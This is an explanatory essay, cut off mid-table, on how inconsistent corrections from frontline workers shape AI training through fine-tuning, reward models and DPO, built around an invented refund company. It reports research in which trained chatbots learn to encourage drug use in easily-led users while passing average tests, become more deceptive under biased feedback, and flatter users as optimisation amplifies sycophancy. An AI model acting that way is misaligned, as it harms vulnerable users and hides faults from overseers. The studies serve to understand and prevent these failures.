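# Keeping human feedback consistent when many frontline workers correct an AI system

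## What frontline corrections are and how an AI system learns from them

In many workplaces, an AI system now produces a draft and a person checks it before it is used. For example, a support agent reads a suggested reply to a customer, a clinical coder checks the diagnosis codes that software proposed for a hospital stay, and a content moderator confirms or overturns a classifier's decision on a post. Whatever these people change, reject or add is a correction, and engineers can use it to train the system further. They are frontline workers, who correct the system as one part of a job they hold for other reasons.

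Companies want these corrections because little else can show whether the system did well. *CARE* (2026), a paper on AI customer service in live use, reports that such systems now resolve a substantial share of conversations from start to finish, including refunds and compensation. It also reports that no automatic check can certify a whole conversation as correct. A refund reply has no win or loss to learn from, as a chess game does, and the nearest thing to a result is the judgement of somebody who knows the rules. Clinical coding is also becoming more automated. Swansea Bay University Health Board, in Wales, planned to have an auto-coding model running in neurology by the end of 2025 and to auto-code 900 episodes of care a month across three specialties a year later, with human coders still working alongside it.

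Workers are supposed to make corrections according to a standard (a written rule or rubric), but they apply it unevenly. A model trained on their corrections learns whatever patterns they contain, including ones that nobody wrote down or wanted.

### An invented example: refund replies at three sites

The company in this example is invented. It sells kitchen goods online, and an AI assistant drafts its replies to refund requests. Workers at three sites read the drafts and send, edit or reject them. (A site is a team, office or contractor whose workers share managers, habits and incentives.) Site A is the company's own office. Contractors run the other two: at Site B managers watch how much money goes out in refunds, and at Site C they watch how quickly cases close. All three sites have the same standard:

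> Refund in full if the customer asks within 30 days of delivery and the item is unused. After 30 days, offer store credit, unless the item arrived faulty.

Two borderline requests serve as the main examples. In the neighbour request, a customer asks for a refund on an unopened kettle 33 days after the courier dropped it off, but a neighbour had the parcel for the first week. The assistant drafts an offer of store credit. The worker at Site A changes this to a full refund, reasoning that delivery happened when the customer got the kettle, 26 days ago. The worker at Site B sends the draft unchanged. The worker at Site C also changes it to a full refund, but because customers who get store credit tend to write back and the case stays open.

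In the loyal-customer request, a customer of ten years wants their money back for an unopened kettle with no faults, 40 days after receiving it in person. The standard clearly requires store credit, and the assistant drafts a reply offering it.

### The kinds of correction

Edits carry the most information. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) treat each edit as a record of the request, the system's draft and the person's final text. They expect edits to be of reasonable quality because people who edit need the result for their own work. But an edit shows only what someone was willing to send. In the trial behind *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), teaching assistants checking AI-written comments on student work rarely asked for a fresh suggestion, because the first was usually "good enough", and made small changes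 by hand. An edit also doesn't record why it was made. In the refund log, the edits from Site A and Site C look identical, though one came from a reading of the rule and the other from a wish to close the case.

Workers may accept an AI's draft without fully agreeing with it, so acceptance is weaker evidence than it looks. In the study *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants who wrote with AI suggestions on screen readily accepted text they agreed with only loosely, and some accepted anything that did not contradict what they had planned. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) trains a small model on users' reactions, and its scoring model treats silence, settling, hedging and thanks for the effort as no clear verdict. The worker at Site B may have read the rule strictly, or may not have read the draft. A rejection is more definite but gives little information about how to fix the problem.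 As *CARE* points out, a failure can start in the model, the written procedure or a software tool, and a bare "no" does not show which.

Some systems show the worker two drafts and ask which is better. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which support agents marked the preferred draft as slightly better, better or significantly better. Because this only compares the drafts with each other, the preferred draft can still be wrong, as it would be if both promised the loyal customer a refund.

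A relabelled case, such as a replaced diagnosis code or a reversed moderation verdict, is easy to count and audit, but it doesn't include the reason for the change unless the worker also writes it down. A note of missing knowledge concerns the documents behind the reply. Agents in the Airbnb pilot could flag a policy or an unrecorded best practice that they had relied on and the system had not found. These notes are useful, but they can also introduce local habits into the official documents. For example, a worker at Site C could sincerely report "we refund long-standing customers" as a practice somebody forgot to write up.

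Workers' corrections sometimes contradict what they do. Zhao and colleagues list common errors such as agents preferring one draft but sending the other, rejecting a draft for its formatting and then using the same formatting, and marking a policy irrelevant after using it to advise the customer. A programme that keeps both the correction and the reply that was sent can compare them.

### From the worker's screen to changed behaviour

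The worker at Site A changed store credit to a full refund. The edit's effect depends on the route by which the AI system learns from it, and a company may use several routes at once.

*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, also used at Airbnb, that writes case notes while an agent deals with a customer. When the agent changes a note, the system logs the versions before and after the edit. The new version goes straight into the prompt, the text the model reads before writing, so later notes on the same case build on it. The model changes only later, in training, and the edits are filtered first because some reflect an agent's personal taste or the needs of one case. A language model and a sample of human reviewers check the edited notes, a stronger model rewrites the ones that fail,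 and only before-and-after pairs that show a clear improvement become training data. On 1,200 cases, the model trained with this feedback scored 0.885 on an average of completeness, truthfulness and conciseness, against 0.879 for its predecessor. The difference is statistically significant but small, and because the edits were so heavily filtered and rewritten, it hardly measures what training on raw edits would have done.

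*Fine-tuning on edited answers.* Fine-tuning means continuing the training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. Here the customer's request is the input and the worker's final reply is the target. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to raise the average over all examples of

log π(y′ | x)

where π(y′ | x) is the probability that the model gives the edited reply y′ after reading request x. With enough edits like the one at Site A, the assistant starts to draft full refunds for requests that resemble the neighbour request. The original draft plays no part in this calculation.

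A *preference pair* is two candidate outputs with a record of which one a person chose. Workers can supply one by choosing between drafts. An edit also yields one without extra work, with the edited reply as the winner and the draft as the loser. Developers can use these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies. In the usual form, the chance that a person prefers y′ to y is σ(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)), where r(x, y) is the score for reply y to input x, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The assistant then writes many practice replies, most of which no worker sees. The reward model scores them, and further training shifts the assistant towards high-scoring replies.

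Direct preference training leaves out the separate scorer. Its best-known version, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the average of

log σ( β log [π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] )

where π₀ is the model before this training and β sets how much weight a departure from it carries. Put in words, training pushes the edited reply to gain more probability, relative to the starting model, than the rejected draft does.

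Misra and colleagues use the size of the same edit as a third signal, measured by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final text. Engineers can train a model to predict the edit size and then train the assistant to keep it low. An untouched draft has an edit size of zero, so drafts that a worker sends unread are scored as perfect.

The choice of training method matters when workers fix only some of a draft's faults. Misra and colleagues tested this with simulated users, which were language models with hidden preferences. Some fixed every fault in a draft, and others fixed only a few at a time. For summaries, the untrained assistant's drafts needed edits of about 0.95, measured relative to draft length. Fine-tuning on thorough edits cut this to 0.54, but fine-tuning on partial edits only cut it to 0.93. DPO reached 0.83 on partial edits,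 but on thorough edits it did worse than no training, at 1.08. For emails, DPO did best in both conditions. Because the users were simulated, the exact figures should not be applied to real support teams. But fine-tuning's weakness on partial edits follows from the method, which trains the assistant to imitate the worker's final version, including any faults left in it.

*Retraining document search.* Many assistants look up company documents before they write. A search model turns the request and every stored passage into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the request's. A ranking model then puts the best few on top. In the system that Zhao and colleagues built, passages that agents marked relevant or helpful became positive examples for both models, and passages marked irrelevant became negative ones. They also gave the search model random passages as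 easy negatives. Suppose the worker at Site A marks a page on missed deliveries as relevant to the neighbour request. After retraining, similar requests bring up that page, and the drafting model writes a different reply because it receives different text, even if its own weights have not changed.

*Changing the knowledge base.* The knowledge base is the collection of documents that the search draws on. Somebody at the invented company could add the rule that delivery counts from the day the customer receives the parcel. The next search can find it without any training, but somebody has to write it. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026), on a support system at the cloud provider Volcano Engine, identifies a delay between when new knowledge appears, such as news of an outage, and when the system has it. Anyone can read, date and delete an entry in a document, whereas a habit in a model's weights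 is much harder to find, let alone remove.

### Four sources of inconsistency

Suppose the log contains different answers from workers to requests like the neighbour's. These differences could have at least four causes, which call for different remedies. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to distinguish most of them. It models an annotator's error as the sum of the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies and momentary noise, then adds a term for annotators who hold different views of the right answer.

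A random slip is a one-off error, as when a tired worker reads 33 days as 23 but would get it right tomorrow. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that individual annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of those inconsistencies were presumably changes of mind rather than slips.

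Severity is a worker's steady tendency to judge more harshly or more leniently than others on the same cases. Which direction counts as severe depends on the task. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which deals with hate-speech labels, defines a severe rater as one with a high threshold for hatefulness, who therefore flags fewer comments. In the refund example, a severe worker refuses more refunds. A whole site can be severe, and Site B may well be.

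Drift is a change over time in how a worker or group applies the standard. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows individual people through sessions of labelling 200 images. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved, held steady, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers chose these people because their performance drifted, so they are not typical. Over a longer span, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports on three annotators who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, in eight batches. Agreement fell by more than 32 points on a 100-point scale during the work. It was almost perfect for tweets the annotators had labelled within a minute of each other, and much lower for those labelled more than a day apart. People who label within the same minute may also be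 sitting together, which would inflate agreement. Drift is not always a decline in quality. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) investigates whether changes in annotators' work come from growing competence, random noise or a shifting worldview.

Workers can also disagree about the right answer. The workers at Sites A and B may both be careful and experienced, and each would give the same answer again next week, but they differ because "delivery" can mean the courier's drop-off or the customer's receipt. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two public collections of preference data in which over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error. The paper argues that such variation should not be eliminated. That is reasonable for questions of taste or value, but a company that owes two customers the same treatment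 can decide what "delivery" means, and neither worker has made a mistake until it does.

A single record is not enough to tell apart a slip, severity, disagreement over a rule, and drift. A slip will usually disappear when the same worker judges the same case again. Severity shifts a worker's judgments in the same direction across many cases. Disagreement over a rule is concentrated where the rule's wording is open to interpretation, and drift becomes visible only when someone sorts the judgments by date.

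Even with repeated judgments, whether errors come mainly from the items or the annotators depends on what counts as an error. Chew and colleagues analysed 500 language puzzles that four annotators labelled and then judged again two months later. When any departure from the consensus counted as an error, errors varied more between items (standard deviation 0.74) than between annotators (0.30). When an error was a label that the annotator later rejected, the standard deviation fell to 0.05 between items and rose to 1.19 between annotators. Four people are too few to show reliably how much annotators differ in general.

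### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement is how often two people give the same judgment on the same case. Accuracy is how often a judgment matches the correct answer under the standard. Five workers at Site C who see the loyal-customer request may all replace the store credit with a refund, in which case they would have perfect agreement but zero accuracy.

High agreement by itself therefore proves little about accuracy, whichever statistic is used. If workers drift in the same way, their agreement stays the same while their accuracy falls. Low agreement is more informative, because if a case has one right answer and two workers give different ones, at least one of them is wrong. For the neighbour request, nobody can compute accuracy until someone with authority decides what "delivery" means.

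### Why call centres, clinical coding and content moderation are useful precedents

Employers had to manage this problem long before anyone trained a language model on the results. In call centres, supervisors commonly score a small sample of each agent's calls against a form, and the scores can affect bonuses and discipline. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual arrangement for content moderation at a large network. Classifiers pass doubtful posts to a large pool of trained, paid reviewers, who apply written policies that keep changing. The network removes a post if multiple reviewers agree that it breaks the rules, and it uses labelled examples to fine-tune classifiers. The removal rule uses agreement as a proxy for accuracy, presumably because an expert ruling on every post would cost far too much.

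Clinical coding is the closest match because its auditors check accuracy against one national standard. Coders translate patients' records into codes for diagnoses and procedures, which the NHS uses for purposes including planning and payment. NHS England's *Data Security Standard 1* (2023) asked hospital trusts providing acute care to audit at least 200 episodes a year, or 2% if that was fewer. To meet the standard, a trust had to code at least 90% of main diagnoses and procedures correctly, and at least 80% of secondary ones. The audit therefore judged a year of work from a small sample, as most feedback programmes will.

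The auditors must also separate coder errors from errors with another cause, such as poor documentation, though both count against the trust's score. Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust (2023) allows a local coding agreement only where national guidance is silent, and any later national guidance replaces it at once. Under Digital Health and Care Wales' *Clinical Coding Audit Methodology*, if a local policy requires coders to break the national standard, the result is a non-coder error. Similarly, if a manager at Site C had told the five workers to refund loyal customers, the cause would be the instruction. Retraining the workers would not correct it, and their edits would still be wrong as training data.

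## How disagreement, habit and drift change what the model learns

Random slips cancel out over thousands of corrections, so engineers who know that single corrections are unreliable often rely on volume, although this requires extra labels. Volume does not cancel out a habit shared by a whole site or corrections made under a rule that has since changed. Simple arithmetic on the refund company, which is invented along with its rates, shows why.

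### Random slips

Suppose that careful workers would prefer a full refund to store credit in 80% of some type of request, so p = 0.8. Sometimes a worker slips and records the opposite of what they meant. Call the chance of this the flip rate, e. A preference for a refund then reaches the log in two ways. Either the worker prefers a refund and records it correctly, with probability p(1 − e), or the worker prefers store credit and slips, with probability (1 − p)e. Together these give

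observed rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

With p = 0.8 and e = 0.2, the observed rate is 68%, so most entries in the log are still for the refund. Slips pull every rate towards 50%, but they move it past 50% only if workers slip more than half the time.

From such data, a reward model learns a gap between two replies' scores equal to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). That gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75, so the model still scores the refund higher, but by only about half the margin it should.

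Engineers who know e can correct for the slips by computing p = (observed rate − e) / (1 − 2e). Dividing by 1 − 2e, here 0.6, magnifies the sampling error. With n labels, the variance of the estimate is 0.68 × 0.32 / (0.6² × n), or about 0.60/n, compared with 0.8 × 0.2 / n = 0.16/n when nobody slips. The company therefore needs about 3.8 times as many labels to estimate p equally well, which is expensive but does solve the problem.

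A flip rate of 20% is realistic. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of more than 20% noise in many preference datasets. In the paper's model of carelessness, an inattentive annotator picks at random and is right half the time, so a 20% flip rate would mean that people were not paying attention 40% of the time. These datasets don't record frontline work, where the rate could be higher or lower.

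Models get worse gradually as researchers deliberately flip more labels. In one test in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), a model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) beat its starting version 85.4% of the time with no labels flipped and 80.4% with 20% flipped. With 40% flipped, it won 69.8% of the time, so training still improved the model.

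Identifying individual slips is harder than averaging over them. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) calculate the lowest error rate any method could achieve with one label per case, even if it knew the true preference exactly. If a label is as likely to be flipped as not, that rate is 1 / (1 + exp(|d|)), where d is the log-odds of the true preference. For a preference probability of p = 0.8, it is 20%. So on close cases no software can reliably tell a slip from a sincere minority view, and somebody has to judge the case again.

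All of this assumes that slips occur at random, but workers' habits produce errors that follow a pattern. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random and patterned label flips using a small language model and a public set of human preferences. They measured how often the trained model scored the reply people had chosen above the one they had rejected. The patterned flips tended to favor shorter replies. Once at least 20% of labels were flipped this way, Dr. DPO, a version of DPO designed to withstand wrong labels, did worse than ordinary DPO. Unlike random flips, these flips contain a simple rule, "shorter is better", that a model can learn. That comparison covers one model and one dataset, but *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that ordinary DPO also deteriorated quickly when the chance of a flip depended on the case.

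### A habit that one site shares

At Site C, where managers watch how quickly cases close, the workers are 30% of the workforce but make 55% of the corrections. They approve 90% of borderline refunds, meaning requests like the neighbour request, where the standard's wording leaves room for argument. The workers at Sites A and B together approve 30%. If every correction counts equally, the approval rate in the training data is

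0.55 × 90% + 0.45 × 30% = 63%

If every worker counts equally, it is

0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 30% = 48%

The busiest site therefore sets the policy, though nobody at the company chose this. Giving each worker equal weight isn't automatically right either, since it only weights sites by headcount instead of output. The right rate is the one that follows from the standard once somebody has defined "delivery". If that rate is 40%, the pooled figure is 23 points too high, and collecting more corrections will not lower it. Going from 1,000 corrections to 100,000 only shrinks the margin of error around 63% from about 3 points to about 0.3, which makes the company more certain of the wrong number.

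Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a formula for this. If a fraction f of judgments share a shift of size δ away from a rate p₀, the pooled rate is p₀ + fδ. Here that is 30% + 0.55 × 60 points, again 63%. The result does not depend on the number of judgments. They are concerned that stressful work shifts raters' preferences, a hypothesis they have not yet tested. But the formula holds for any shared shift, including a tendency among workers at every site to go along with the AI's draft.

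Shared habits also make a log less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk borrow a formula from survey research, the Kish design effect, in which N raters working in groups of n are worth only

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. The number ρ measures how alike the judgments within a group are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers' to 1 for identical. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and ρ = 0.1, the answer is about 48. Hiring ten times as many people into the same five groups raises it only to 50, while adding a sixth group of 200 to the original five raises it to 57. Nobody has measured ρ for people who rate AI outputs, so these figures only illustrate the effect. They do suggest that a company wanting to know how its workers in general read a rule should ask people at more sites before it asks more people at the same ones.

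The trained model may also offer refunds much more often than 63% of the time. Fine-tuning on edited answers should roughly reproduce the rate in the log, but preference training can exaggerate it. Under the DPO formula, perfect training would change the model's log-odds by the log-odds in the data divided by β, the setting that holds the model near its starting point. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to offer a refund or store credit. A 63% refund rate in the data has log-odds of 0.53, which becomes 5.3 when divided by β, so the model would offer a refund 99.5% of the time. If each worker had equal weight, the rate in the data would be 48%, and the model would offer a refund 31% of the time. Real training is not perfect, so the actual figures would be less extreme.

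The same calculation shows why slips do less harm than habits. The model ends up choosing refunds more than 99.9% of the time whether the rate is 80% or 68%, so the slips hardly matter. But a shared habit that moves the rate across 50% reverses the model's usual answer.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested this kind of exaggeration on a different habit, raters' preference for answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the final answer more likely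 to repeat the user's error on the questions where agreement scored higher, and more likely to be correct on the rest. Optimisation therefore strengthened whichever tendency the reward model already had. This fits public accounts that blame flattery in released models on giving too much weight to short-term user approval.

### What pooled comparisons add up to

A reward model normally receives the request and the reply, but not who judged them, where or when. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for information that affects a judgment but is missing from the model's input. They prove that when judgments from people with different hidden contexts are pooled, standard preference learning ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

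Training adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted average win rate matches its average win rate in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the reply with the highest average win rate gets the highest score.

This can produce a surprising winner. Suppose the assistant can answer the neighbour request with a full refund, store credit or a request for proof of when the neighbour handed over the parcel. In 60% of judgments the worker likes the refund best, then store credit, then the request for proof. In the other 40% the order is store credit, request for proof, refund. If workers compare each pair equally often, the win rates are:

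| Reply | Against full refund | Against store credit | Against request for proof | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Store credit | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Request for proof | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Although 60% of judgments put the full refund first, store credit gets the highest score because it always ranks above the request for proof.

The result also depends on which drafts the workers see. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the Borda result to DPO and to cases where some replies come up more often than others. By its formula, if the request for proof makes up less than a fifth of the drafts and the other two are equally common, the full refund wins instead. An update that made the assistant ask for proof more often could therefore reverse the ranking without any worker changing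 their mind. In a survey that asked 5,101 people whether they would consider an electric car, Shirali and colleagues found that a modest change in how often each answer served as the alternative changed which answer came first. They point out that the problem remains even with infinite data.

Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The majority's mild preference prevails over the needs of a minority for whom the information is vital. They prove that no method can always recover people's average preferences from anonymous comparisons, however many it has. They also show that pooling is harmless if the hidden differences act like random noise of the same kind on every reply, because the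 learned ranking then matches the average preference. This condition covers ordinary slips, but not disagreements between sites about a rule.

The refund company has a standard, so it does not want its workers' average preference. The Borda count is a problem for the company because its ranking depends on who judged most and which drafts came up, and neither affects whether a reply follows the rule.

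The Borda count also rewards exaggeration. In the example, the workers who favour refunds could claim to like store credit least of all. Store credit's average would then fall to 40%, and the refund would win. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the worst case, a single labeller who deliberately misreports can ruin the policy learned by an existing method. However, any method that removes the incentive to misreport can do k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of labellers. These are theoretical worst cases. Most support agents neither know nor care how their edits affect the model, but a manager whose bonus depends on the refund total might.

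Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on real human judgments, using a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. People had judged half of the comparisons by which reply was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The reward models then scored pairs of replies, one safe and one unsafe, to prompts written to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. They preferred the unsafe reply 3.7% of the time when trained only on the harmlessness judgments, 52.4% when trained only on the helpfulness judgments, and 25.1% when trained on both. The people giving feedback had followed two different instructions, much as workers do at sites with different managers, and the pooled model's preferences matched neither instruction.

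### When each site handles different cases

So far the three sites have shared one stream of requests, but companies often divide the work by language or product. Suppose Site C handles all the German requests, and Sites A and B handle the English ones. Because the language of each request is part of the model's input, the model can learn the two habits separately instead of averaging them. It learns to approve about 90% of borderline refunds in German and 30% in English. Customers with the same problem are then treated differently depending on their language, and the pooled rate of 63% describes neither group.

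Giving every worker equal weight no longer helps, because all the German corrections come from Site C. The gap might even be justified, since consumer law differs between countries and one product may arrive faulty more often than another. No one can tell from the log whether it is, because no two sites have judged the same request.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from language models that simulated users in therapy-like conversations. Most of these users rated responsible advice highly. A minority, whose background descriptions hinted that they were easily led, gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged something harmful, such as drug use. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harm in conversations with them while behaving properly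 with everyone else.

With 2% of users in the vulnerable group, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so average scores did not reveal the problem. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to help, even when they made up 75% of the data. If a habit depends on something visible in the request, correct examples from other kinds of request may not weaken it.

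Williams and colleagues think paid annotators are harder to exploit individually than users, because the model generally has no information about who will judge its answer. This is only partly reassuring for frontline work, because an assistant's input seldom identifies the agent who will read its draft but does include the language and the product, which may be enough to identify the site.

### Experiments with a biased minority

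In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether biased feedback on one subject could make a model less honest on other subjects. They used ChatGPT-5 to write 50 therapy scenarios and other language models to generate about 20,000 user backgrounds and opening messages. In one scenario, an office worker with a history of alcoholism feels a strong urge to start drinking again. Simulated users, some with a benign outlook on their problem and some with a biased one, talked to an assistant and rated its replies. The researchers ranked the conversations by user satisfaction, then either fine-tuned the assistant on the 10,000 best-rated conversations or trained it with KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples, using the 10,000 worst-rated conversations as the bad examples.

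They then gave the assistant a separate deception test, which checks whether a model's final answer contradicts what its own reasoning shows it believes. Before training, it deceived in 26.94% of cases. After training, the rates were:

| Share of biased users | Fine-tuning | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.93% | 27.93% |
| 10% | 30.51% | 31.10% |
| 20% | 28.84% | 30.18% |
| 50% | 33.52% | 31.52% |
| 100% | 36.52% | 32.17% |

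The 10% row is best compared with the 0% row, since both models went through the same kind of training. A biased minority of 10% raised deception by 2.6 points with fine-tuning and 3.2 with KTO. This is weak evidence because the percentages imply a test of roughly 180 questions, so the increase is about five answers and could easily be chance. The deception rate also falls again at 20%. The two methods have identical results at 0%, which suggests that one model served as the baseline for both.

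The overall rise with fine-tuning, from 27.93% to 36.52%, is more convincing. On a second test, which measured honesty under pressure, a biased minority of 5% lowered the score from 47.81 to 44.89 with fine-tuning and from 48.00 to 41.4 with KTO. These results make it plausible that biased feedback also affects behaviour that nobody rated, but they do not establish 10% as a threshold.

Deliberate feedback is a separate risk. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred deliberate feedback signals from one user can have lasting effects on a model.

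Both therapy experiments probably overstate the danger in some respects, because their simulated users differ from employees. The simulated users judged advice about their own lives and had no written rule to apply, whereas a support agent judges replies to someone else and has a standard, training and a reviewer. Employees can often look up the order or the patient record, so they should be less easily fooled by some kinds of false reply. They are also unlikely to reward an assistant for encouraging drug use.

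In other ways, the studies may understate the effect. A simulated user rates one conversation, but an employee may correct thousands of drafts a year, so a biased 10% of workers could supply far more than 10% of the training data. Employees at one site also share managers and targets, so their habits bias the feedback in the same direction. Neither research team tested real users, and both acknowledge this. The percentages do not carry over to the workplace, but the mechanism does, because a model there also connects a feature of the request with the feedback that usually follows it.

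### When the rule changes partway through

Suppose the refund company finally rules on the neighbour request. Delivery now means the moment the courier drops off the parcel, with a few exceptions. Until then workers had approved 90% of such requests, and from the next day they approve 10%. When the company next retrains its assistant, 60% of the corrections in the training window date from before the change. The pooled approval rate is

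0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 10% = 58%

Every worker now follows the new rule, but 58% of the training data still favours a refund, so the model would keep following the old rule. With the DPO settings used earlier, ideal training would produce a model that gives refunds 96% of the time.

The pooled rate falls slowly as new corrections replace old ones. If a share s of the corrections in the window predates the change, the rate is 10% + 80% × s, so it is below 50% only when s is below one half. A company that trains on the latest twelve months of corrections and receives a steady number each month reaches that point after six months, but takes more than eleven to get down to 15%. A company that never discards old corrections gets below 50% only when the new ones outnumber them, so at a steady monthly volume, a programme that was two years old at the change would need two more years. Collecting more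 corrections speeds this up only if they come from after the change.

Ordinary quality checks would miss the problem because nobody has made a mistake. A reviewer who judges each correction by the rule in force when it was made will find every one accurate, and workers who judge the same case in the same week will agree with each other.

Slow drift has a similar effect, even though nobody announces a change. If the approval rate rises steadily from 30% to 50% over the training window, the pooled rate is 40%, which was the workers' rate halfway through. The model therefore lags half a window behind the people correcting it. This is a problem if workers are getting better at applying the standard, because the model is learning from their earlier, worse judgments. If they are getting sloppier, the lag helps by retaining some of their older, better judgments.

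The date of a correction is one of the hidden contexts that Siththaranjan and colleagues list, and among the easiest to reveal to the model. If each training example includes the version of the rule that applied, the model can learn both versions and follow the current one. The company could instead drop the old corrections or have someone relabel them. All three options require a record of which version the worker was applying. A timestamp is a poor substitute when a new rule reaches Site A on Monday and Site C three weeks later.

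## Writing the standard and calibrating workers to it

Recording which version of a rule each worker applied helps only if workers interpret that version the same way. The refund company, for instance, could not relabel its old corrections to neighbour requests until somebody decided what "delivery" means. A company needs to settle disagreements like this before collecting corrections in bulk. Other disagreements are not worth settling, and a few should stay open.

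### Sorting a disputed case

Even people who write their own rules disagree about how to apply them. Volunteer moderators run Reddit's discussion communities and usually agree on the rules among themselves. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which pairs of moderators who judged the same comment disagreed 13% and 23% of the time. Moderators don't have time to vote on every case as a panel, so Koshy and colleagues trained a model to predict how each moderator would vote, so that only cases likely to split the team go to a panel. In a simulation on a large public set of toxicity labels, sending a third of cases to a panel came close to the consistency of sending them all. On a smaller set, for which crowdworkers applied a real community's rule, getting close required sending 60% of cases.

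A vote decides the case but doesn't reveal why people disagreed, and the remedy depends on the reason. When two workers have answered the same case differently, a reviewer can make four checks, in an order that avoids debating the rule over what was only a slip:

1. Ask both workers to judge the case again a few days later, without showing them their earlier answers. If one of them switches and they now agree, the cause was probably a slip. The reviewer corrects the record and leaves the rule alone.
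2. Compare what each worker could see. If one had the courier's tracking page open and the other had only the customer's message, they were judging different cases. The remedy is to put the missing fact on every worker's screen. If nobody has the fact, the standard needs a line on what to ask the customer.
3. Ask each worker to point to the words of the standard that they relied on. If they read the same words differently, or can't find any that apply, the rule is ambiguous or has a gap. Someone with authority chooses a reading and amends the text, and the company relabels earlier corrections to similar cases.
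4. Check whether both answers comply with the standard on any reasonable reading. If they do, both are acceptable. The reviewer records that and keeps the pair out of preference training, where one of the two would have to lose.

Asking workers to point to the words behind their decision also separates the two refund examples. In the neighbour request, the workers at Sites A and B would both point to "delivery". In the loyal-customer request, a worker who gave a refund could not point to anything, so rewriting the rule would be wasted effort. The worker needs to learn the rule, or the manager does if they told the worker to ignore it.

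### Whether a dispute needs a single answer

Large platforms generally need hundreds or thousands of reviewers to reach the same decision about the same post, and careful study of a post is worthwhile only in a tiny fraction of cases. Policy teams therefore write rules that leave as little as possible to personal judgment. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) reports that frontline reviewers at these platforms are "largely not allowed to use discretion". A refund company has a similar reason to limit discretion, since it owes customers with the same problem the same treatment.

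Two papers object to reducing people's judgments to one answer, on different grounds. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that doing so erases valid alternatives. For example, someone asked when Malaysia became independent might answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. The researchers had 20 Malaysians judge AI replies to 107 prompts on subjects such as language, religion and work. Three people judged three replies to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. On 85 of the prompts (79%), a majority accepted more than one reply.

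The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the replies they saw. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The researchers had also told participants that there was no single correct answer. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For example, on a prompt about whether a private company should use Malay, some people accepted a second reply because it explained the tension between national identity and business practice. Chua and colleagues' point about forced choices doesn't depend on the percentage. If people must pick one of two replies, the data will always contain a winner, even when they thought both were fine.

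Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise a more basic doubt, which is that people may never have held some of the preferences on record. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. The paper sorts responses into four types, each with its own remedy:

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real view | Exclude it or give it less weight |
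| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot from whatever stood out | Ask the question better and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A fault in the process, such as a misread task | Fix the form or screen the annotators |
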